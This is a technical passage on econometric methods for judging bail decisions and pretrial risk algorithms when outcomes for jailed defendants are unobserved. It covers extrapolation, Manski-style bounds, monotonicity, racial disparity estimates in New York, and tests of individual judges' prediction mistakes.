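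Arnold and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Judge $j$ ranks defendants from 0 to 1 by how unsuitable they seem for release, and releases everyone up to $\kappa_j$, which is therefore the judge's release rate. Different judges may rank the same defendant differently. Among defendants whom judge $j$ ranks at $v$, the offence rate is $\mu + \lambda_j(v - \tfrac12)$, where $\mu$ is the average risk of all defendants and $\lambda_j$ measures how well the judge's ranking tracks risk. The offence rate among the people judge $j$ releases is then

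$$\mu + \tfrac12 \lambda_j(\kappa_j - 1).$$

When $\kappa_j = 1$, the second term disappears and the rate equals $\mu$, however skilled the judge is.

Skill still affects the shape of the curve before it reaches 100%. If lenient and strict judges are equally skilled on average, a straight line is correct. If average skill rises or falls steadily with leniency, the correct curve is quadratic. In the two-judge example, the answer of 23.3% requires both judges to have a $\lambda$ of 0.67. The answer of 22% fits the same records if $\lambda$ is 0.6 for judge B and 0.4 for judge A, which would mean the stricter judge is better at sorting defendants. Choosing a straight line therefore means assuming that judges' average skill does not vary with their leniency.

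Sigstad (2024), in *Marginal Treatment Effects and Monotonicity*, also concludes that this kind of extrapolation works without monotonicity, as long as the curve is correct at the end point. This is useful in New York, where offence rates among released defendants differed quite a lot between judges with similar release rates. If all judges had ranked defendants in the same order, those with equal release rates would have released the same kinds of people, and the offence rates would have differed only by chance.

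### Average risk in New York

The 2022 study uses New York arrests from the same five years as the contraction study, but counts either a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended as misconduct. It covers 595,186 cases with white or Black defendants, heard by 268 judges. The researchers use a linear regression to compare judges who worked in the same courtroom and shift, on the same day of the week and in the same month. The regression assumes that differences between courtrooms and periods shift all judges' release rates by similar amounts.

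They fit three curves to the judges' results: a straight line, a quadratic and a local linear curve, which gives most weight to judges whose release rates are close to the point being estimated. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, later refitted the same curves to the judge-level figures, weighting the judges slightly differently, and calculated what each curve implies about the defendants whom judges had jailed.

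| Curve | Average risk, 2022 study (white / Black) | Average risk, refitted (white / Black) | Implied risk of jailed defendants, refitted (white / Black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% / 40.0% | 33.5% / 40.0% | 54.8% / 56.3% |
| Quadratic | 31.9% / 39.4% | 36.2% / 42.8% | 66.4% / 65.6% |
| Local linear | 34.6% / 43.6% | 35.0% / 43.6% | 61.3% / 68.3% |

All of these averages are well above the misconduct rates among released defendants, which were about 27% for white defendants and 33% for Black defendants. This suggests judges tended to jail riskier people. But the size of the difference depends on which curve is used. The quadratic estimates rose by 3 to 4 percentage points in the refit, even though the judges were the same. For jailed Black defendants, the implied risk ranges from 56% to 68%. The local linear estimate of 43.6% for all Black defendants is slightly above the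 range of 32.3% to 43.5% that Kolesár and colleagues estimate without assuming any curve.

Arnold and colleagues tested the curves on predicted misconduct, which they could calculate for every defendant from the recorded features. They extrapolated the average prediction among released defendants to full release and compared the result with the actual average for all defendants. All three curves came close, although the local linear curve's 95% confidence interval narrowly missed the actual average for white defendants. The test supports the curves for the part of risk that the records capture, but it cannot show whether the same shapes are right for risks that judges noticed and the records omit. Those unrecorded risks are the main reason for using this method.

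### Release decisions for equally risky defendants

Each racial group's average risk is enough to measure whether judges treated equally risky Black and white defendants differently. Within the same courts and periods, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Some of this gap could reflect differences in misconduct potential, $Y^*$, meaning whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again if released. Arnold and colleagues therefore compare white and Black defendants with the same $Y^*$. They call the remaining difference in release rates disparate impact, after the legal doctrine that covers practices with discriminatory effects, regardless of intent.

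Nobody knows $Y^*$ for an individual in jail, but the calculation only needs totals. For racial group $r$ with average risk $\mu_r$, the release rates for people who would and would not commit misconduct are

$$\frac{P(D=1,\,Y^*=1 \mid r)}{\mu_r} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{P(D=1,\,Y^*=0 \mid r)}{1-\mu_r}.$$

The court records contain both numerators, and extrapolation gives an estimate of $\mu_r$. With the local linear estimates and the judge-level data that Kolesár and colleagues report, these formulas give release rates of about 60% for white defendants and 53% for Black defendants among those who would commit misconduct if released. Among those who would not, the rates are about 85% and 83%. Weighting the two gaps by each category's share of all defendants gives an average gap of about 4.3 percentage points.

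The published estimate, from the local linear fit, is 4.2 points, or 62% of the original gap. The straight line and the quadratic both give 5.4 points, or 79%. Arnold and colleagues treat the local linear result as the most conservative of the three. If its estimate for white defendants is kept, the average risk of Black defendants would have to be 51.6%, rather than 43.6%, to eliminate the disparity. The choice of curve therefore affects the size of the disparity much more than whether there is one. Kolesár and colleagues also find a positive disparity without using a curve.

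When Arnold and colleagues allowed judges' behaviour to change over time in different ways, the estimates stayed similar but became too imprecise to rule out zero. New arrests may be a biased measure of new crimes. If police arrest Black defendants more readily for the same conduct, the study overstates their risk and probably understates the disparity. Counting only missed court dates, which this bias affects less, gave a similar result.

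### Scoring an algorithm on everyone

Evaluating an algorithm also requires knowing how its predictions relate to outcomes across all defendants. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, extrapolate this relationship in the same way as average risk. Let $T$ equal 1 if the algorithm recommends release. Separately by race, they calculate the average of $T \cdot Y^*$ among the people each judge released and extend the curve to a release rate of 100%. This gives the share of all defendants of each race who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm would release. Because the algorithm makes a recommendation for everyone, the method works even for complicated algorithms.

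They applied it to boosted decision trees trained on data about released defendants that excluded race. When the algorithm's release rate was set to match the judges' 73%, it recommended release about 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. An estimate from released defendants alone was only 1.2 points lower, so the missing outcomes had little effect on the measured disparity in this case.

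The 2024 study, which an economics journal published in 2025, uses extrapolation to train a model as well as to score it. It covers 567,687 New York cases and 265 judges. Judges released 72% of the defendants, and some judges released 85% or more. The model is linear: it predicts risk as $X'\beta$, a weighted sum of 12 recorded features such as age group, type of charge and prior convictions. Its mean squared error across all defendants is

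$$E[(Y^*-X'\beta)^2] = E[Y^{*2}] - 2E[X'Y^*]\beta + \beta'E[XX']\beta.$$

The last term contains only recorded features, so the researchers can calculate it directly. For the other two, they need the average of $Y^*$, which equals the average of $Y^{*2}$ because the label is 0 or 1, and the average of each feature multiplied by $Y^*$. They extrapolate each of these from the judges' released defendants. The same averages also determine the weights that minimise the error for everyone:

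$$\beta^U = E[XX']^{-1}E[XY^*].$$

In the two-judge example, an algorithm that assigned everyone a 16% risk had a mean squared error of 0.134 on the labelled cases. Its error on all 100 defendants is 0.184 if their average risk is 23.3%, and 0.175 if their average risk is 22%. The choice of curve therefore affects the algorithm's score as well as the estimate of average risk.

In New York, a conventional model trained only on released defendants had an estimated error of 0.24 across all defendants. Retraining it with the extrapolated averages reduced the error by about 12.5%. Much of the difference between the models may come from their predictions for defendants whom judges jailed. The conventional model's average predicted risk is 32.7% for all defendants and 30.3% for those released, which matches the released group's actual misconduct rate. These averages imply a predicted risk of about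 39% for jailed defendants, while the extrapolations from the 2022 data imply 55% to 68%. Either judges responded to risks that these 12 features miss, or the curves overstate the risk of jailed defendants. The contraction study's imputation used more detailed records and a different label, so this comparison does not show how wrong that imputation was.

The 12.5% improvement is weaker evidence than a test on new cases with known outcomes would be. The retrained model uses the weights that minimise the estimated error, so it cannot do worse than the conventional model on the same extrapolated averages. The difference between their errors is exactly

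$$E[(X'\beta - X'\beta^U)^2],$$

the average squared difference between their predictions. A reduction of 12.5% from 0.24 means that the two models' predictions differ by about 17 percentage points in root-mean-square terms. If the extrapolated averages are correct, the conventional model was badly wrong about many defendants. If they contain errors, some of the apparent improvement comes from fitting those errors.

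### Removing the racial gap in risk scores

The conventional model also gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher, on average, than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Arnold and colleagues measure this gap as $\Delta$ in the regression

$$\hat Y = \alpha + \Delta G + \phi Y^* + \varepsilon,$$

where $\hat Y$ is the model's prediction. The model did not use race, so the gap comes from its inputs. For each input $X_k$, the researchers estimate the difference $\Gamma_k$ between Black and white defendants with the same $Y^*$. In a linear model, the total gap is

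$$\Delta = \sum_k \Gamma_k\beta_k.$$

For example, suppose Black defendants are 8 percentage points more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, perhaps because of past discrimination by police or prosecutors. If the model adds 20 points of risk for a conviction, conviction history adds $0.08 \times 20 = 1.6$ points to the gap.

The adjustment subtracts each difference from the Black defendants' inputs before training:

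$$\tilde X_k = X_k - \Gamma_k G.$$

In the example, a Black defendant with a prior felony conviction gets a value of 0.92 instead of 1, and one without gets −0.08 instead of 0. Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential then have the same inputs on average, so any linear model trained on those inputs has a gap of zero.

Correcting for the missing outcomes does not by itself remove the gap. Without the adjustment, the retrained model had a gap of 2.7 points, almost the same as the conventional model's 2.5, because retraining changes the weights $\beta_k$ but not the differences in the inputs. The retrained model's gap also depends on the curve used for extrapolation, since that curve affects its weights. The gap was 2.1 points with a straight line and 4.2 with a quadratic. The conventional model's weights do not depend on the extrapolation, and its estimated gap stayed between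 2.4 and 2.7 points.

With both the correction and the adjustment, the gap fell to zero and the estimated error was 12.1% lower than the conventional model's. The researchers call this a "free lunch" because both fairness and accuracy improved. The correction for missing outcomes increased accuracy, and the adjustment reversed a small part of that gain.

The zero gap is not independent evidence that the adjustment works, because the researchers used the same estimates of $\Gamma_k$ to adjust the inputs and to measure the result. In a more informative check, they estimated the adjustment and trained the model using only released defendants, then used the extrapolated averages to measure the gap for all defendants. The gap was 0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.4. A court in New York could therefore have removed most of the gap without using differences between judges, but it would still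 have needed those differences to check the result for all defendants.

The adjustment also requires the court to use each defendant's race when calculating a score. Arnold and colleagues note that using race could expose the court to a disparate treatment claim under US law, while leaving the gap in place could expose it to a disparate impact claim.

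## What bail data show without assuming that judges rank defendants alike

Extrapolation gives a single figure for the average risk of all defendants, but the figure depends on which curve the analyst chooses. The judges' records can also limit the average without any curve, and without assuming that judges rank defendants in the same order, but only to a range. The width of that range depends on what the court wants to know.

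### The range that one judge's records allow

When researchers observe an outcome only for selected cases, they can still bound its average if they know its smallest and largest possible values, as Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, pointed out. A defendant either would or would not offend, so the label can only be 0 or 1. For any judge $z$, the share of all defendants who would offend if released has two parts:

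$$P(Y^*=1) = P(Y^*=1, D=1 \mid Z=z) + P(Y^*=1, D=0 \mid Z=z).$$

Random assignment and exclusion make the left-hand side the same for every judge. The court records contain the first part, which is the share of judge $z$'s cases that end in release and an offence. The second part is the share whom the judge jails but who would have offended. Nobody observes it, but it cannot be less than zero or more than the whole share jailed. Therefore

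$$P(Y^*=1, D=1 \mid Z=z) \;\le\; P(Y^*=1) \;\le\; 1 - P(Y^*=0, D=1 \mid Z=z).$$

The lower limit applies if none of the jailed defendants would offend, and the upper limit applies if all of them would. The gap between them is the share of defendants the judge jails. A larger sample makes each limit more precise but doesn't bring the two closer.

In the running example, these limits are the 18% and 28% calculated earlier from judge A's records. Judge B releases 60 of 100 defendants, of whom 6 offend and 54 do not, so judge B's records give limits of 6% and 46%.

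Worst-case calculations of this kind have often seemed too pessimistic to be useful. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recounts that three statisticians proposed one for survey non-response in 1954, and that one of them, William Cochran, later dismissed its error figures as too large to help. Judge B's range of 40 percentage points supports Cochran's view. But a court has many judges, and their ranges all describe the same group of people.

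### Combining the judges

The true rate must lie inside every judge's interval, so it lies between the highest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits. For judges A and B, that range is 18% to 28%, because judge A's interval lies within judge B's.

This range excludes the 16% an analyst would get by pooling the labelled cases. At least 36 of the 200 defendants would offend, and only 24 of them appear in the records, so at least 12 of the 50 jailed defendants would offend, an average risk of at least 24%. If all 200 defendants have the same recorded features, the court's records show that selection on observables is false.

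The range also limits what an algorithm's error can be. An algorithm that gives everyone a 16% risk had a mean squared error of 0.134 on the labelled cases. If the rate for all defendants is $p$, its error on all of them is $0.0256 + 0.68p$, which is between 0.148 and 0.216. The labelled cases therefore understate its error, but we don't know exactly by how much. An algorithm whose scores vary with recorded features needs a separate interval for each feature profile. Chen and colleagues show that such intervals are tight, meaning that no narrower interval follows from the same assumptions.

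Now suppose the court also has a judge C, who releases 85 of 100 defendants, of whom 10 offend.

| | Released | Offend | Do not offend | Possible rate for all defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90 | 18 | 72 | 18% to 28% |
| Judge B | 60 | 6 | 54 | 6% to 46% |
| Judge C | 85 | 10 | 75 | 10% to 25% |
| All three | | | | 18% to 25% |

Judge C releases 75 people who do not offend, and judge A releases 72. At least 3 of the 10 defendants whom judge A jails would therefore not have offended, which lowers the upper limit from 28% to 25%.

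Judge C provides this limit despite being stricter than judge A and having a wider interval. Manski's 2026 paper gives a similar example with three clinicians, whose records put a patient's chance of survival at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100%. Together these intervals imply a chance of 50% to 60%, and the narrowest one, 40% to 70%, doesn't affect the result.

The intervals can also fail to overlap. A fourth judge who released 95 defendants, of whom only 8 offended, would put the rate for everyone between 8% and 13%, while judge A's records put it at 18% or more. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, explains that an empty intersection refutes the assumption that the groups share the same average outcome. Either the judges' caseloads differed in risk, or the judges affected defendants' behaviour in some way other than by releasing them. Overlapping intervals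 do not prove that the assumption holds, since a small difference between caseloads could easily go unnoticed.

### Why assuming a shared ranking does not narrow the range

Judge C's records also refute monotonicity. If the judges ranked defendants alike, judge A would release all 85 defendants whom judge C would release, plus 5 more. Judge A's released defendants commit 18 offences and judge C's commit 10, so those 5 would have to include 8 offenders. The formula for the marginal cases gives them an offence rate of $8/5$, or 160%, which is impossible.

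The range of 18% to 25% remains valid because it does not assume that the judges rank defendants alike. It is narrower than judge A's own interval because judges A and C disagree about whom to release.

If monotonicity did hold, no other judge would release any of the 10 defendants whom judge A jails, so the court's records would contain no information about them. They could all be safe or all be dangerous, so the range would be judge A's 18% to 28%. Intersecting the judges' intervals would give the same range, because no other interval could rule out any part of judge A's. Adding monotonicity to random assignment and exclusion therefore either contradicts the records or leaves the range unchanged. In the three-judge example, an analyst who assumed monotonicity and used only the most lenient judge would report a range three points wider than necessary.

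Balke and Pearl proved this in the 1990s for two decision-makers and a yes-or-no outcome. Heckman and Vytlacil's *Instrumental Variables, Selection Models, and Tight Bounds on the Average Treatment Effect* (2001) compared Manski's bounds with those from a model in which everyone shares a ranking. Bai, Huang and colleagues' *On the Identifying Power of Generalized Monotonicity for Average Treatment Effects* (2024) extended Balke and Pearl's result to many decision-makers, treatments and outcome values. Kolesár and colleagues extend it to policies that change only some decisions. They prove that if the outcome under detention is already known, as it is in bail, monotonicity doesn't narrow the range for a policy that only adds releases. Average monotonicity is a weaker assumption, so it doesn't narrow the range in these cases either.

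When the outcome under detention is unknown, as in a study of later earnings, the same result holds if the policy releases at least everyone the most lenient judge would release. For other policies, monotonicity can sometimes help. Kamat (2018), in *On the Identifying Content of Instrument Monotonicity*, shows that it can narrow the possible relationships between each person's two potential outcomes, even when it adds no information about the average of either one. Kolesár and colleagues construct a case in which this matters for a policy, but they describe it as quite extreme.

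The 40% offence rate among the marginal cases of judges A and B still depends on monotonicity, and the range for all defendants cannot replace it. If 12 of judge B's 60 released defendants had offended instead of 6, the range from these two judges would still be 18% to 28%, but the rate for the marginal cases would fall to 20%. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, objects to reporting bounds alone for this reason and recommends reporting both. Manski disagrees, arguing that economists study the marginal cases because they can get an exact answer, even though that answer has little bearing on policy. Imbens has the better argument if a court only wants judge B to release the same people as judge A, but not if an algorithm will choose from the full list.

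### What the never-labelled cases hide

Under monotonicity, which means that judges rank defendants alike, the width of the range equals the share of never-labelled cases, which is 10% for judges A and B. Bai and colleagues show that under this assumption, the data determine the average outcome exactly only if some decision-maker treats everyone, which in bail means releasing every defendant.

If judges disagree, the never-labelled group is smaller than the group jailed by the most lenient judge, and it may be empty. The range can remain wide even if the group is empty. In the earlier version of the two-judge example in which only judge B would release the last 10 defendants, everyone has a chance of release and the true offence rate is 18%. But each defendant appears before only one judge, so the court never learns whether judge A would have jailed the people judge B released. The records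 are therefore the same as if 10 people had no chance of release, and the range is still 18% to 28%.

### Calculating bounds for other policies

Intersecting intervals is enough when the policy is to release everyone. For policies that change only some decisions, Kolesár and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest and smallest values of a weighted sum under linear constraints.

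One could sort defendants into types according to what every judge would decide about them now and under the new policy. Each judge has four possible pairs of decisions, so $K$ judges produce $4^K$ types, or about $10^{18}$ for 30 judges. Even if the policy never leads a judge to jail someone whom the same judge now releases, $3^{30}$ types remain, or about 200 trillion.

Most of this detail doesn't affect the answer. Because each defendant has only one judge, neither the court records nor the total number of offences depends on whether two judges would agree about the same person. The programme can therefore use a separate table for each judge. Let $q_z(y, d_0, d_1)$ be the share of defendants who have label $y$, and for whom judge $z$ makes decision $d_0$ now and $d_1$ under the policy. The offence rate under the policy is

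$$\sum_z P(Z=z)\,\bigl[\,q_z(1,0,1) + q_z(1,1,1)\,\bigr].$$

The programme finds the largest and smallest values of this sum under three conditions:

1. Each table matches the judge's actual numbers of released offenders and released non-offenders.
2. All the tables contain the same share of people who would offend, because random assignment makes the caseloads alike.
3. The entries in each table are at least zero and add up to one.

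Each judge's table has eight entries, so the number of unknowns grows in proportion to the number of judges, from 240 for 30 judges to 480 for 60. A computer can solve the problem quickly.

Any tables that meet these conditions could describe a single group of defendants. The proof constructs a group in which, among people with the same label, each judge decides independently of the others, with the frequencies in that judge's table. This group reproduces every table and all the court records. The construction works because nothing requires the judges to agree. If an analyst limits how the judges' decisions can differ, the programme needs additional constraints to connect the tables.

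### Releasing every defendant in New York

Kolesár and colleagues applied these methods to the judge-level figures from Arnold and colleagues' 2022 study, in which misconduct means missing court or being arrested again. For each race, they combined judges who had fewer than 300 cases involving defendants of that race, leaving 167 judges or groups of judges for Black defendants and 160 for white defendants. The ranges below rely only on the assumptions of random assignment and exclusion.

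| | Range | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct if all Black defendants were released | 32.3% to 43.5% | 29.2% to 49.1% |
| Misconduct if all white defendants were released | 28.1% to 39.2% | 23.4% to 41.9% |
| Misconduct among jailed Black defendants, if released | 30.8% to 67.9% | 20.9% to 86.3% |
| Misconduct among jailed white defendants, if released | 31.9% to 79.2% | 12.0% to 90.7% |
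| Racial gap in release rates at equal misconduct potential | 4.0 to 8.2 points | 1.0 to 9.6 points |

Much of this precision comes from differences between judges. Judges released 69.7% of Black defendants, and 22.9% of all Black defendants were released and then committed misconduct. Without the judges' identities, the misconduct rate if all Black defendants were released could be anywhere from 22.9% to 53.2%. Comparing the judges narrows this range from about 30 points to 11.

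Arnold and colleagues calculated bounds on the racial disparity from the combined records of all judges. These bounds ranged from −1 to 10 points, so they could not rule out equal treatment. The judge-by-judge bounds do rule it out, even after allowing for sampling error. The finding of a racial disparity therefore does not depend on any extrapolation curve.

The bounds provide much less support for the claim that judges jailed the riskier defendants. Among released Black defendants, 32.9% committed misconduct, which is within the estimated range for those jailed. The Black defendants whom judges jailed may therefore have been no riskier, on average, than those they released. For white defendants, the estimated range for those jailed is entirely above the 26.9% rate among those released, but the confidence interval extends down to 12.0%. The estimates of 55% to 68% for jailed defendants rely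 heavily on the curves used to extrapolate.

Sampling error can also make the estimated ranges too narrow. The highest of 167 estimated lower limits is likely to be too high by chance, and the lowest upper limit is likely to be too low. *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* (Manski and Pepper, 2009) studies this bias. In New York, it was severe enough that the estimated intervals had no overlap until Kolesár and colleagues combined the judges with few cases. The estimated range may therefore be narrow partly by chance and partly because judges really disagree.

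To account for this, the researchers widened all the judges' intervals together before intersecting them. The resulting confidence intervals barely changed when the researchers kept every judge separate. The interval for the racial gap, for example, became 0.9 to 9.9 points. Because the researchers had only summary figures for each judge, the intervals don't include the uncertainty from adjusting for court and time, which seems to be small.

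If New York had released everyone, recorded misconduct among Black defendants would have risen by at least 6.3 points, according to the confidence interval. Some increase is inevitable, since people in jail cannot miss court. The calculation assumes that the policy would not change how defendants behave. This could be wrong if, for instance, the certainty of release made arrest less of a deterrent.

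### Asking strict judges to release more people

A court is less likely to release everyone than to encourage strict judges to release more people. Kolesár and colleagues consider a quota that requires the strictest 90% of judges to match the average release rate of the most lenient 10%, which is 80.2% for Black defendants and 83.2% for white defendants. They assume judges would continue to release everyone they release now. Under the quota, judges would release about another 10.5% of all Black defendants and 6.7% of all white defendants.

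Without further assumptions, the misconduct rate among these additional people could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because strict judges might fill their quotas entirely with never-labelled defendants. In the two-judge example, suppose the court tells judge B to release 70 people instead of 60. Judge B could add the 10 defendants whom judge A also jails, and nobody knows whether they would offend. Monotonicity doesn't narrow this range, because it concerns only the judges' current decisions and doesn't restrict whom judge B would release to meet the quota.

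The missing assumption is policy invariance, which requires that the judges share one ranking and that the policy changes only how far down the ranking each judge goes. Under this assumption, if judge B had to release 90 people, B would release the same 90 as judge A. The additional 30 would be the marginal cases, with a known offence rate of 40%. Economists often rely on policy invariance when they use differences between judges to predict the effects of a reform. The assumption is stronger than monotonicity, so records that refute monotonicity, such as judge C's, also refute policy invariance.

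Kolesár and colleagues therefore relax the requirement of perfect agreement by limiting how often a strict judge under the quota would jail someone whom a lenient judge would release. Suppose judge B, when releasing 90 people, may leave out at most 3 of judge A's 90. Judge B could replace 3 people who offend with 3 who don't, or the reverse, so the total number of offences would be between 15 and 21. Subtracting the 6 offences among the people judge B already releases leaves 9 to 15 among the additional 30, a rate of 30% to 50%.

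For New York, the researchers set the limit at an average of 2.5% for Black defendants and 2.1% for white defendants, based on how often judges on São Paulo appeal panels disagreed. They also tried assuming that the additional people released would be at least as risky on average as those the judge already releases, and no riskier than those who stay in jail. The table gives the resulting misconduct rates for this additional group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

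| Assumptions added | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% (0% to 100%) | 0% to 100% (0% to 100%) |
| Risk order | 32.3% to 66.5% (16.4% to 100%) | 26.2% to 77.2% (9.9% to 100%) |
| Limited disagreement | 44.9% to 58.0% (26.3% to 76.7%) | 35.7% to 76.9% (17.0% to 91.1%) |
| Both | 46.7% to 56.3% (26.3% to 76.7%) | 37.7% to 75.2% (17.0% to 91.1%) |

Most of the narrowing in the ranges comes from limiting how often judges can disagree, so the result depends on whether bail judges in New York would agree as often as appeal judges in Brazil. The calculation treats members of an appeal panel as if each had decided alone. If they influence one another, judges working separately would disagree more often, and the ranges should be wider.

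The assumption about risk order has a different weakness, which is that it takes for granted part of what a comparison with an algorithm is supposed to test, namely that judges sort defendants correctly on average. An analyst who suspects that judges jail many low-risk people while releasing high-risk ones has little reason to accept the assumption.

A court could avoid both assumptions by reassigning cases. If the most lenient 10% of judges heard every case, the release rate would be the same as under the quota, and random assignment alone would be enough to predict the effect on misconduct. Misconduct would rise by 5.6 percentage points for Black defendants and 3.8 for white defendants, or 53.2 and 56.6 additional cases of misconduct per 100 additional releases. The quota is harder to evaluate because the strict judges choose which additional defendants to release. A rule that released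 everyone with a particular record would also remove this uncertainty, because the intersected intervals for that record would apply directly, but the uncertainty would remain if an algorithm only advised judges.

The same difficulty affects a study of prosecutors in Suffolk County, Massachusetts. Agan, Doleac and Harvey (2023) concluded that defendants in nonviolent misdemeanour cases would probably have less later contact with the justice system if strict prosecutors acted more like lenient ones, who drop more cases. Kolesár and colleagues reanalysed 67,060 of these cases, using a new criminal complaint within two years as the outcome. Defendants can face a new complaint whether or not the prosecutor drops the original case, so the outcome is not known in advance under either decision. Reassigning every case to the most lenient 10% of prosecutors would have reduced the complaint rate by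 1.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 0.1 to 3.3. But under a quota that let strict prosecutors choose which additional cases to drop, the rate could have fallen or risen by as much as 9 points. Limits on disagreement alone could rule out an increase only if the prosecutors agreed more closely than the São Paulo judges did. A statistical test had already rejected monotonicity in three of the county's nine courts.

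## Testing individual judges against an algorithm

Contraction compares groups of judges, and extrapolation and bounds describe a court's defendants, so none of these methods shows whether a particular judge predicts badly or has a high threshold for detention. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) tests whether a New York judge's decisions could have come from accurate predictions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studies judges in another city who see an algorithm's recommendation before they decide, and estimates whether their overrides improve on it.

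### What accurate predictions rule out

The 2022 working paper of Rambachan's article sets out the test in detail. Let $c_1$ be the cost, in the judge's own view, of releasing a defendant who then misses court, and $c_0$ the cost of jailing one who would have appeared. If the defendant will miss court with probability $p$, release has an expected cost of $pc_1$ and detention one of $(1-p)c_0$. The judge therefore releases the defendant when

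$$p \le \tau = \frac{c_0}{c_0+c_1}.$$

We don't know the judge's costs, so we don't know the threshold $\tau$. We don't know $p$ either, because it may depend on unobservables. But if the judge predicts accurately, everyone released has a risk of at most $\tau$ and everyone jailed has a risk of at least $\tau$. The same must hold for averages. For any two groups of defendants $x$ and $x'$ with the same threshold,

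$$P(Y^*=1 \mid D=1, x) \;\le\; \tau \;\le\; P(Y^*=1 \mid D=0, x').$$

So no group of released defendants can be riskier than any group of jailed ones. Rambachan also proves the converse, that if no pair of groups breaks this rule, some set of costs and some private information would justify every decision the judge made.

The court records contain only the left-hand side. Other judges' records put an upper limit on the right-hand side, through the bounds described in the previous section.

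Suppose a judge hears 100 defendants with many past missed court dates and 100 with clean records. The judge releases 50 of those with past missed dates, and 25 of them miss court again (50%). The judge releases 80 of those with clean records, of whom 8 miss court (10%), and jails the other 20. From this judge's records alone, we can't rule out that all 20 would have missed court, since the judge may have noticed something at the hearing that set them apart.

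But a more lenient colleague, who hears a random share of the same court's cases, releases 95 of every 100 defendants with clean records, and 10 of the 95 miss court. Even if the other 5 would all have missed court, the total would be only 15 in 100. The judge released 8 of those 15, so at most 7 of the 20 the judge jailed, or 35%, would have missed court. The judge fails the test because no threshold can be both at least 50%, as the releases require, and at most 35%, as the detentions require.

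Like the earlier bounds, the 35% limit does not require monotonicity, so the two judges can have different costs and notice different things.

### Preferences that the test excludes

The contradiction disappears if the judge has a separate threshold for each kind of record. A judge who was especially reluctant to jail people with past missed court dates could knowingly release them at a 50% risk. Rambachan shows that if preferences may depend on every recorded feature, the test cannot detect a mistake as long as the bounds allow the jailed defendants in each group to be at least as risky as the released ones. It also cannot detect one if there are no bounds on the jailed defendants' risk, because the judge might have had perfect private information.

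An analyst therefore has to decide in advance which features can affect a judge's preferences. Rambachan tries four versions: no features, race alone, race plus age (25 and under, or over 25), and race plus whether the charge is a felony. In each version, all other features, both recorded ones such as past convictions and unobserved ones, may change the judge's prediction but not the threshold.

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) gives family circumstances as an example of how the test could go wrong. A judge may learn in court that a defendant is married, a fact missing from the data. If such circumstances made defendants more likely to miss court and also made the judge more reluctant to jail them, the judge could fail the test while predicting perfectly.

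A failed test therefore means that the judge either predicts badly or cares about something the analyst excluded. New York law required judges to consider only whether defendants would return to court, so a court might object to either problem. A risk score could help a judge who predicts badly, but a judge who knowingly releases risky defendants because of their family circumstances would learn little from it.

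### Results for the 25 busiest judges

Rambachan tested the 25 New York judges with the most cases, using arrests from the same five years as the contraction study. Each judge heard at least 5,000 cases, and together they heard 243,118. Even so, few defendants shared exactly the same record. The 569,256 cases in the full sample had 134,062 different combinations of features, and the busiest judge had fewer than two cases per combination.

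To get larger groups, Rambachan trained a model on defendants whom other judges had released and sorted each judge's defendants into tenths by predicted risk. The test compares released defendants in the riskier half with jailed defendants in the safer half. Grouping defendants this way can hide a judge's mistakes but cannot create false ones, because if every risk in a group is below the threshold, the average is too.

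| Features that may affect preferences | Judges who failed at the 5% level | Judges who failed after correction for 25 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

With 25 tests at the 5% level, one or two judges could fail by chance even if all of them predicted accurately. The figures in the last column are adjusted for this. The lowest, 5 of the 25 judges, matches the published article's conclusion that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes. This figure covers only the busiest judges, not all 265 in the sample. The judges who passed may also have made mistakes that went undetected because the bounds were too wide or there were too few data.

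In principle, allowing more features to affect preferences makes it harder to find fault with a judge. But the figure in the last row is higher, probably because Rambachan predicted risk and formed the tenths separately for each set of preferences, so the rows compare different groups of defendants.

Rambachan and Ludwig repeated the test with other outcomes. At least 64% of the judges failed when the outcome was either a missed court date or a new arrest. When the test allowed judges to give different weights to missed court dates, non-violent crime and violent crime, at least 20% still failed. The original result is therefore less likely to have come from judges trying to prevent crime instead of missed court dates.

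### Which defendants the judges misjudged

For every judge who failed before the correction, the largest contradiction involved defendants in the riskiest 20% or the safest 20%. When Rambachan and Ludwig tested only the middle 60%, all the judges passed. This is partly because contradictions are easiest to find between groups whose risks are far apart, so passing in the middle is weak evidence that judges predict well there.

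For 75% of these judges, the largest contradiction concerned Black defendants when preferences could depend on race and age. The share was 93% when preferences could depend on race and felony charge. Only about half of the judges' defendants were Black. One reason for caution is that Rambachan's check for random assignment failed among young Black defendants, although the imbalances were small. It passed in all the other groups.

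Rambachan also estimated how the judges misread risk. In one of the paper's illustrations, the true chance of missing court is 20% for one group of defendants and 80% for another, so the odds are 1 to 4 and 4 to 1, a sixteenfold difference. A judge who acts as if the chances were one third and two thirds, a fourfold difference in odds, underreacts to the defendants' records. Among the judges who failed the test, every estimate precise enough to be informative showed underreaction between the safest and riskiest tenths of defendants.

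For each judge who failed the test, Rambachan and Ludwig calculated the smallest share of cases that must involve mistakes to explain the contradictions. The median share was 31% when preferences could depend on race and age, and 24% when they could depend on race and felony charge. These figures include judges who failed before the correction for multiple tests but passed after it. The data predate New York's 2019 bail reform, which changed when judges could set bail.

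### Replacing some or all of a judge's decisions

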